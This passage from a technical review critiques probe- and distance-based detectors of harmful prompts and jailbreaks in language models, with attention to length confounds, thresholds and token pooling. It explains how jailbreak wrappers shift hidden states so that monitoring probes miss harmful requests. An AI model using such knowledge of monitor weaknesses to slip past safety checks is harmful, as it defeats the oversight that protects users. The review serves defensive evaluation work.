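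A badly placed threshold could explain some of this, since the results include accuracy at only one threshold and no AUROC. But it can't explain why, in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. At those thresholds, it did worse than flagging prompts at random. This is probably because some probes learned from their training data to distinguish questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist of instructions, so a probe that had learned this difference would classify AdvBench prompts as safe.

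Next, they trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often each word or short phrase occurs. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar datasets, and mostly above 95%. This shows that the usual test is easy to pass without understanding a request, but it doesn't show that the probes pass it the same way. The classifier adds up a contribution from every word, so its score can depend on a prompt's length as well as its vocabulary.

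In the most direct experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones, and asked it to preserve the grammar and the number of words. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then ran the rewrites through probes trained on the original harmful prompts and a harmless dataset. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites as harmful.

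In the paraphrase test, GPT-4o reworded the harmless rewrites to change their sentence patterns while keeping their meaning. The table shows the share of prompts flagged by probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless dataset, before and after paraphrasing.

| Model | Original dataset | Harmless rewrites flagged | Flagged after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
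| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that the probes learn two kinds of surface feature, instruction patterns and trigger words. An instruction pattern is the phrasing and sentence structure that harmful prompts in a dataset share. The probes flag rewrites, which keep this pattern, but usually pass paraphrases, which break it. Trigger words led the probes to raise false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, which contain alarming words such as "kill" in harmless contexts.

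The rewrites are strong evidence that these probes don't isolate harm. They are weaker evidence about which surface feature the probes use, because they keep both the structure and the length of the originals, so a detector that measured only length would flag them too. The paraphrases change the sentence pattern but probably also the length, and Wang and colleagues report no token counts for them.

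The paraphrase test also has no version with harmful prompts. The probes classified most unfamiliar harmful prompts as safe, so they might do the same with nearly anything GPT-4o reworded. If they still flagged paraphrases of the original harmful prompts, they would have to be using something beyond the sentence pattern. Matching each paraphrase to its original in number of tokens would also control for length.

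The evidence that trigger words cause false alarms is weaker. The probes flag most of the harmless rewrites, even though these have lost most of their dangerous terms, so a false alarm doesn't require trigger words. XSTest's safe questions do contain such words, but they also come from a new source, and either could explain the false alarms. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the same questions would show how many of the false alarms came from the word itself.

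Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as well as the support vector machine on familiar data, and about as badly on the rewrites. Probes on base models failed on unfamiliar data as badly as those on instruction-tuned models. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words into a request, reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar prompts. This also suggests that surface features are enough to pass that test.

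When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They infer that the models understand harm and the probes fail to extract that understanding. This is plausible, but word counts can also separate these datasets. Asking the models about the harmless rewrites would have been a better test.

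The experiments use trained classifiers, but a detector that compared Euclidean distances to a harmful and a safe centroid would probably make the same mistake. When Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation, the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites formed similar clusters. Mahalanobis distance might do better if the reference prompts differed enough in structure for it to discount those differences.

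### Training on more datasets

One reply is that *False Sense of Security* trained its probes on too little variety, with only one harmful and one harmless dataset for each. Fomin trained logistic-regression probes on a collection of 18 datasets, leaving out one at a time to test on. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The probe detected 91% of AdvBench without training on it, far more than Wang and colleagues' probes did, but only 43% of HarmBench.

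Some of the improvement on AdvBench comes from having HarmBench in the training data. When Fomin left both datasets out of training, the probe caught 45% of their prompts, down from 71%. A single-layer detector based on Mahalanobis distance to two centroids did slightly better than logistic regression on AdvBench and slightly worse on HarmBench. Its overall accuracy was lower (76.0% versus 81.8%), mostly because it missed malicious instructions hidden in emails and other documents. It also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts and emails.

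The threshold explains some of the remaining loss. Fomin's probes used a threshold of 0.5, but the threshold with the highest F1 across all the datasets was 0.01. Reading the final token of the chat template instead of the end of the user's message also changed detection, raising it on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowering it on a set of malicious emails from 71% to 29%.

Fomin also tried to remove what the probes had learned about the datasets. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from its hidden state with 89% accuracy. He found the 16 directions most useful for identifying the dataset and projected them out before training the probe. Accuracy on the left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Projecting out these directions has a similar problem to regressing length out. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious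 or entirely harmless, so directions that identify the dataset also carry information about harm.

Training on more datasets does not control for length. Fomin's collection ranges from one-sentence requests to emails, so length probably helps identify which dataset a prompt came from. A detector that relied on length could do well on a left-out dataset if harmful prompts were longer than harmless ones in both that dataset and the training data, or shorter in both.

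*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) also tests probes only on unseen benchmarks, but it adds a 29-token instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the message, and trains the probe on the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This consistently improved detection. Even an instruction with meaningless category names improved the ranking of prompts, and naming the real categories, malicious and benign, helped at low false-alarm rates. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that models can recognise more harm than an ordinary probe extracts. However, the instruction adds the same number of tokens to every prompt, so any difference in length between harmful and harmless prompts remains.

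### Harmless look-alikes

Pairing similar harmful and harmless requests makes the test much stricter. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses 450 manually reviewed pairs in which both requests concern the same material but only one seeks harmful help. On its main set of 70 pairs, a threshold set on broader data blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests with Llama.

A probe can rank the two requests in every pair correctly and still fail in this way. Suppose the harmful requests in three pairs score 2, 5 and 8, and their harmless counterparts score 1, 4 and 7. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones. The AUROC over all the prompts is 0.67, because the topic affects the score more than harm does. Papers that use matched pairs should therefore report results at a common threshold as well as the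 share of pairs ranked correctly.

Look-alikes can also go into the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tries this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For each attack that uses a formatted template, it adds a clean twin that has the same tool output at the same point in the conversation but no injection. This cut the same classifier's false alarm rate on such twins from 59% to 17%. On applications absent from training, the false alarm rate on twins fell from 39% to 6%, but detection of plainly worded attacks also fell, from 89% to 58%. The AUROC on those applications hardly changed (0.91 to 0.92), so the new training data seems to have made the detector less likely to flag anything. The twins control for context and formatting better than for length, because they lack the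 injected text and are therefore probably shorter than the attacks.

Writing pairs on a large scale can introduce new trigger words. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write harmful and harmless pairs based on requests from 31 public sources. The procedure counted how often each word appeared on only one side of a pair, and listed lopsided words for use on the other side. After the pairs were written, those in which only the harmful request used "never" still outnumbered those in which only the harmless one did by 13,896. The word "own" had the opposite imbalance, with a difference of 14,815 pairs. A final round of edits reduced these differences to 7,377 and 5,988, which a probe could still exploit. Balancing words doesn't by itself balance length, although pairs that differ by only a few words will be nearly equal in length.

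### Detectors that transferred between datasets

Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 small models seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. He fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, then tested them on datasets he had not used for fitting. The table gives the Soft-AUC direction's AUROC, averaged over the models.

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's safe questions |
|---|---|---|
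| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The lowest result for any one model was 0.941. The two studies measure different things, since AUROC doesn't depend on whether a threshold carries over to new data. Their training data also differ. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist of instructions, so sentence form was less likely to separate the training classes, and Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation. His results make it doubtful that every probe fails as badly as the ones in *False Sense of Security*.

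Transfer between datasets doesn't rule out length as the explanation. The three harmful datasets all contain short, direct requests. If these all tend to be shorter than the Alpaca and XSTest prompts, or all tend to be longer, a direction that tracked length would transfer just as one that tracked harm would. Llorente-Saguer compared his detector with perplexity and with a random direction, but not with token count. The random direction reached an AUROC of up to 0.74 on the combined test set, where chance would rarely produce more than about 0.53. Some broad difference other than harm may therefore separate these prompts. Length is a plausible explanation with max-pooled states, and testing token count would take minutes.

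Transfer to a new test set is more convincing when the set's harmful and harmless prompts are similar in length and vocabulary, as they are in XSTest. MLPM's high score on XSTest is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to harm than a high AUROC on unmatched datasets, but only for short, plainly worded questions.

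## Harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a story, a role for the model to play or rules for how it must answer. The wrapper makes the prompt longer, changes its style and alters the last-token state, and any of these changes could cause a detector to miss the request. If the detector does flag the prompt, it may be responding to the wrapper instead of the request. Testing it on harmless requests in the same wrappers would show which one it responds to.

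*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) measured how wrappers change hidden states in four chat models. It defined a harmfulness direction as the mean difference between the hidden states of harmful questions and those of harmless rewrites. At the end of the prompt, successful jailbreaks mostly had a lower cosine similarity with this direction than the same questions without a wrapper. But larger drops did not consistently go with higher success rates. One role-play jailbreak succeeded on 97% of questions with a Qwen model, despite having one of the smaller drops. A model can therefore answer a wrapped request while its hidden state still looks fairly harmful, so a detector might still catch the request.

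### Plain and wrapped versions of the same requests

In the safety system SafeSwitch, a probe checks the hidden state at the prompt's last token and turns on a refusal module if it flags the prompt. Doda (2026) tested such probes on three models in *Before the Last Token*. The probes reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers before classifying it and were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful test prompts were requests from the SorryBench collection, first on their own and then inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench.

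| Prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest's safe questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of XSTest's safe questions. The probes catch at least 96% of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests aren't the main problem. Raising the limit of 64 numbers to 1,024 lifted detection from 72% to 78% on Llama, hardly changed it on Mistral and lowered it from 64% to 56% on OLMo3, so the limit isn't the main problem either.

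Doda compared the average last-token states of caught and missed jailbreaks. The difference between them had a cosine similarity of 0.32 to 0.39 with the mean difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. Within the 64-dimensional subspace that the probe uses, the similarity rose to 0.68 to 0.78. Doda infers that the probe catches a jailbreak when its last-token state still projects onto the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts, and misses it when the wrapper moves the state away from that direction.

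The higher figures result partly from how the jailbreaks were sorted. The probe learned to separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its output determines which jailbreaks count as caught. Within the probe's subspace, caught and missed jailbreaks must therefore differ along much the same direction as plain harmful and harmless prompts. The figures for the full space are more informative, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of only about 0.016.

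Missed jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts mostly in directions outside the probe's subspace. The subspace contains only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of that difference, compared with 9.0% to 12.6% for plain harmful prompts and an average of 1.6% for a random direction. The harmless prompts in the comparison had no wrappers, so much of the difference must come from the wrapper's length and style. Doda treats the probe's small share as a blind spot, but a probe that relied on this difference would also flag harmless requests in the same templates.

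### Which final token

In a templated prompt, "the last token" can mean the last token of the user's text or the last template marker. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two positions in three chat models, using the hidden state's cosine similarity to two centroids, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered.

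At the last token of the user's text, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered mostly lay nearer to the harmful centroid, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay nearer to the harmless one. At the last template marker, the pattern reversed for both groups, so the hidden state there seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A jailbreak that suppresses refusal would therefore tend to evade a detector that uses the hidden state at that marker, which may explain some of the SafeSwitch probes' misses.

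Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that uses the hidden state at the last token of the user's text. Its score is the difference between the two cosines, averaged over all layers, so the norm of the hidden state can't affect it. The detector needs 100 examples of each class. Among jailbreaks that had succeeded against the model, it caught 91% to 100% of those with optimised suffixes, 54% to 100% of those with templates and 42% to 75% of those that reworded the request persuasively. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 18% of the persuasive ones. But the harmless test questions had no wrappers, so Latent Guard's false-alarm rate on harmless wrapped prompts is unknown.

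### Taking the highest score

A wrapped prompt still contains the harmful request, so a detector could check for it at earlier tokens. Doda ran the same probe on every token of the missed jailbreaks. Text matching located the original request in 35% of these prompts on Llama, 55% on Mistral and 39% on OLMo3. In every prompt where the request was located, the probe's score passed the threshold at some point within it. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the final token averaged 0.174. For plain harmful requests, the score was still high at the final token.

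Flagging a prompt by its highest token score catches every jailbreak, but it also flags every safe XSTest question. On Llama, the highest score in a safe question also averages 0.998. So although the score clearly drops at the end of a jailbreak, the earlier peak is weak evidence that the probe detected harm there.

One reason the maximum fails is that every token is another chance for a false alarm. If each token of a safe prompt independently passes the threshold with probability $q$, a prompt of $T$ tokens passes with probability

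$$1-(1-q)^T .$$

If $q$ is 5%, the chance that at least one token exceeds the threshold is 64% for a 20-token prompt and almost 100% for a 500-token prompt. Neighbouring tokens have similar scores, so the chance actually rises more slowly with length, but longer prompts still tend to have higher maximum scores.

XSTest's questions are short, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so nothing in its training kept its scores low elsewhere. If every prompt starts with the same marker, a high score on that token would flag them all and could cause the entire failure. Reporting where the maximum occurs would show whether this happens. The weakness also appears in tasks unrelated to harm. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the last token separated true from false answers and positive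 from negative reviews better than the maximum did in all three models they tested.

### Averages, maxima and windows

Averaging the token scores avoids this problem but dilutes a short request in a long prompt. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a probe that does this. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 2, one alarming word in a safe prompt scores 5, and every other token scores 0.

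| Prompt | Mean | Maximum | Highest 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone, 20 tokens | 2.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| The same request in a 500-token jailbreak | 0.08 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Safe prompt with one alarming word, 20 tokens | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 |

Only the window score ranks both harmful prompts above the safe one. The example favours the window score, though, because a safe medical or chemical text may contain many alarming words in a row, which could give it a high score too.

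Taking a maximum can work if the probe is designed for it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes for Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and included harmless security questions in the training data. One design takes the highest token score for each of several learned directions and adds them up. Another takes the highest weighted average over 10-token windows. Both were meant to handle long prompts after training only on short ones, and the first did so better than a probe that averages. But none of the team's techniques significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

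*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms on harmless text that contains chemical, biological or nuclear terms. Its probe reads the whole exchange, including the answer. It averages token scores over 16-token windows and then averages the eight highest windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 36% more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes. Using eight windows was meant to require evidence from several places, but the windows overlap. One extreme token raises 16 consecutive windows, so the eight highest could all contain that token. The averaging within each window, and a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges, may do more to reduce false alarms than the number of windows.

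### A model of the whole prompt

Doda replaced the maximum with a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence as moving between a few unobserved modes. (The usual term is "hidden states", which here would be confusing.) The method first compresses every token's vector to 64 numbers. It then fits one Markov model to plain harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, each with two modes. Each mode is a bell-shaped cloud of token vectors, with its own probabilities for what comes next. Let $P_H$ and $P_B$ be the probability densities that the harmful and harmless models give to a new prompt's compressed vectors $z_1,\dots,z_T$. The score is

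$$s=\frac1T\,\log\frac{P_H(z_1,\dots,z_T)}{P_B(z_1,\dots,z_T)} .$$

This is closely related to the two-centroid rule. With a single mode per class, the score would reduce to

$$s=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(d_{\text{benign}}^2(z_t)-d_{\text{harm}}^2(z_t)\right)+\text{constant},$$

where $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations. The detector would then compare every token with two centroids and average the results. The second mode allows for different kinds of tokens and the order in which they occur. Doda doesn't compare the two-mode version with this simpler one, so it isn't clear whether the order of the tokens matters.

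| Model | Jailbreaks caught | Probe's misses recovered | XSTest's safe questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model catches more jailbreaks than the probe and raises fewer false alarms on every model, even though Doda set its threshold using only plain prompts. But every wrapped prompt in the test was harmful, and the safe prompts were single questions, so a rule that flagged every prompt above a certain length might do just as well.

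Doda measured the rank correlation between prompt length and score within each source and found values between −0.03 and 0.29 for jailbreaks and between 0.30 and 0.48 for XSTest. These results support Doda's conclusion that the score isn't purely a proxy for length, but they also show that longer safe questions tend to look more harmful. The jailbreaks are probably far longer than any XSTest question, so even a moderate length effect could matter. Doda calls the method a diagnostic, not a finished detector, and lists length-controlled jailbreaks as future work. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts written in jailbreak style would supply the missing comparison.

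*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) provides direct evidence that wrappers can trigger signals associated with harm. It traces the activity of attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, back to individual tokens. The harmful request's tokens affected two groups of heads about equally, but the wrapper's tokens strongly suppressed one group and strongly activated the other. A detector that uses the activated group would partly be detecting the wrapper.

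### Distances while the model writes

*TrajGuard* measures distances after the answer has begun. It reports that, at the end of a jailbreak prompt, the hidden state often lies among those of harmless prompts, then drifts towards the malicious region as the model writes a harmful answer. The drift took more than 37 tokens with Llama-2-7B and happened almost at once with Vicuna-7B.

The detector takes its two regions from 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions, at eight layers. At each new token, it averages the last three tokens' states and computes, for each layer,

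$$r=d_{\text{benign}}-d_{\text{malicious}} .$$

It smooths $r$ over the last eight tokens, discarding outliers, and averages over the layers to get $\bar r_t$. The running score is then

$$p_t=0.2\,\bar r_t+0.8\,p_{t-1}.$$

If $\bar r$ jumped from 0 to 10 and stayed there, $p$ would be 2 after one token, 4.9 after three and 8.9 after ten. An alarm is triggered when the score stays above its threshold for three tokens in a row. The system then pauses while a language model classifies the text so far as harmful or safe. By default, this is the same model that is writing the answer. If the text is classified as safe, the score goes back to zero and the answer continues.

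TrajGuard had a defence rate of 95%, averaged over 12 kinds of attack and four models. This includes attacks that the models resisted without help. Without a defence, the models gave harmful answers to about 65% of the attacks. TrajGuard lowered this to about 5%, so it stopped roughly 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Its judge runs only after a distance alarm, so the distances must have raised an alarm for at least that share of them. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that read only the prompts, let 8% of attacks succeed, but it did slightly better than TrajGuard on Mistral-7B.

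The judge keeps the false-alarm rate acceptable. Vicuna-7B already refused 37% of XSTest's safe questions, and the full system raised that share by 1.5 points and added no refusals on Alpaca. When the distance alarm stopped answers without calling the judge, false alarms on the harmless test prompts rose by 18.4 points. The threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 0.5%, but TrajGuard called the judge 0.06 times per Alpaca prompt and 0.47 times per XSTest question. XSTest's sensitive questions evidently produce different hidden states from the harmless prompts used for calibration.

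Requiring three high scores in a row matters because a long answer offers many chances for an alarm, which is also why the maximum over tokens fails. When one high score was enough, the full system's added false alarms rose from 1.5 to 8.9 points, while successful attacks fell from 5% to 2%. Requiring five in a row lowered the added false alarms to 0.8 points but let 10% of attacks through.

Because the detector uses a short, fixed window, prompt length can't affect it by diluting an average. But the wrapper can still influence every answer token through attention, and the harmless test again includes no wrapped requests. The alarm also came only after about 18 to 33 tokens for most attacks, and after 86 for one that uses nested fiction. By then, a service that displays text as the model writes it would already have shown part of the answer.

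The paper also tests a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The text gives the rate of successful attacks as 0.05%, but the table's figure of 0.05 is a fraction, so the rate is 5%. Without the model's undefended rate, it's impossible to tell how much TrajGuard reduces successful attacks.

### The first eight tokens of an answer

*The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, a small study by Xu at Dartmouth College, uses only the start of the model's answer. Xu added an optimised suffix to each of 800 harmful prompts and ran them through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which refused 752 and complied with 47. For each answer, Xu averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens, then calculated the mean Euclidean distance from that average to the five nearest reference refusals and to the five nearest reference harmful answers. The score is the distance to refusals minus the distance to harmful answers.

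The AUROC was 0.960 on a held-out test set of 226 refusals and 14 harmful answers, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.587. The second measure averages precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, over all levels of recall. Random scores would give about 0.06, because 14 of the 240 answers are harmful.

The reported accuracy (0.883) and F1 (0.481) differ mainly because refusals far outnumber harmful answers. Together, they imply that the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 refusals, a false-alarm rate of 12%. Only 13 of the 40 flagged answers were harmful, a precision of 32.5%. With equal numbers of refusals and harmful answers, the same error rates would give a precision of 89%.

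Xu attributes the lower figure to the wide scatter of the harmful answers, and that scatter probably contributes. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.960 with this class ratio would give an area of about 0.74. But 14 examples are too few to conclude much from the remaining gap.

The harmful test answers were on average slightly nearer to the refusals (2.91) than to other harmful answers (2.98). The size of the reference sets could explain this, since there were 526 refusals but only 33 harmful answers, and the five nearest points are usually closer in a denser set. Equal-sized reference sets would remove this bias.

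Xu's detector classifies answers, not prompts. The refusals and the harmful answers both followed harmful prompts with suffixes, so the test controls for prompt format better than the other jailbreak tests do. But a refusal usually begins with recognisable words, and Xu used such words to label the answers. A plain text search of the first eight tokens might separate the two groups as well as the hidden states do. The AUROC also doesn't measure how well the detector distinguishes harmful help from ordinary help, because the test used to compute it left out answers to harmless prompts.

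### What each position offers

| Tokens read | Gain under jailbreaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | One vector with access to the whole prompt, before any answer | The wrapper can hide the request |
| All prompt tokens | Can find a short request in a long prompt | More chances for false alarms, and more ways for length to affect the score |
| First answer tokens | Show whether the model is refusing | Opening words may reveal as much, and harm may come later |
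| Running window over the answer | Can catch harm that the prompt disguises | Part of the answer already exists when the alarm comes |

An operator who needs to identify users who attempt attacks must check the prompts, because a refused attack leaves no harmful answer to detect. If the goal is only to stop harmful text, the operator can check the model's answers instead and doesn't have to interrupt a model that is already refusing.

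Using more tokens from the end of a prompt doesn't necessarily improve detection. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* found that on LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, averaging the hidden states of the last five tokens worked less well than using the last token alone, and averaging over all tokens did worse still.

Diffusion language models start with a row of blank answer positions and fill them in over several steps, so a detector can read the hidden states at those positions before they contain any words. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) trains one classifier on the prompt and another on these blank positions. For an attack that mixes text with blanks to confuse the model, the second classifier caught many harmful requests that the first missed. Ordinary language models write one token at a time, so they have no such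 positions to read.
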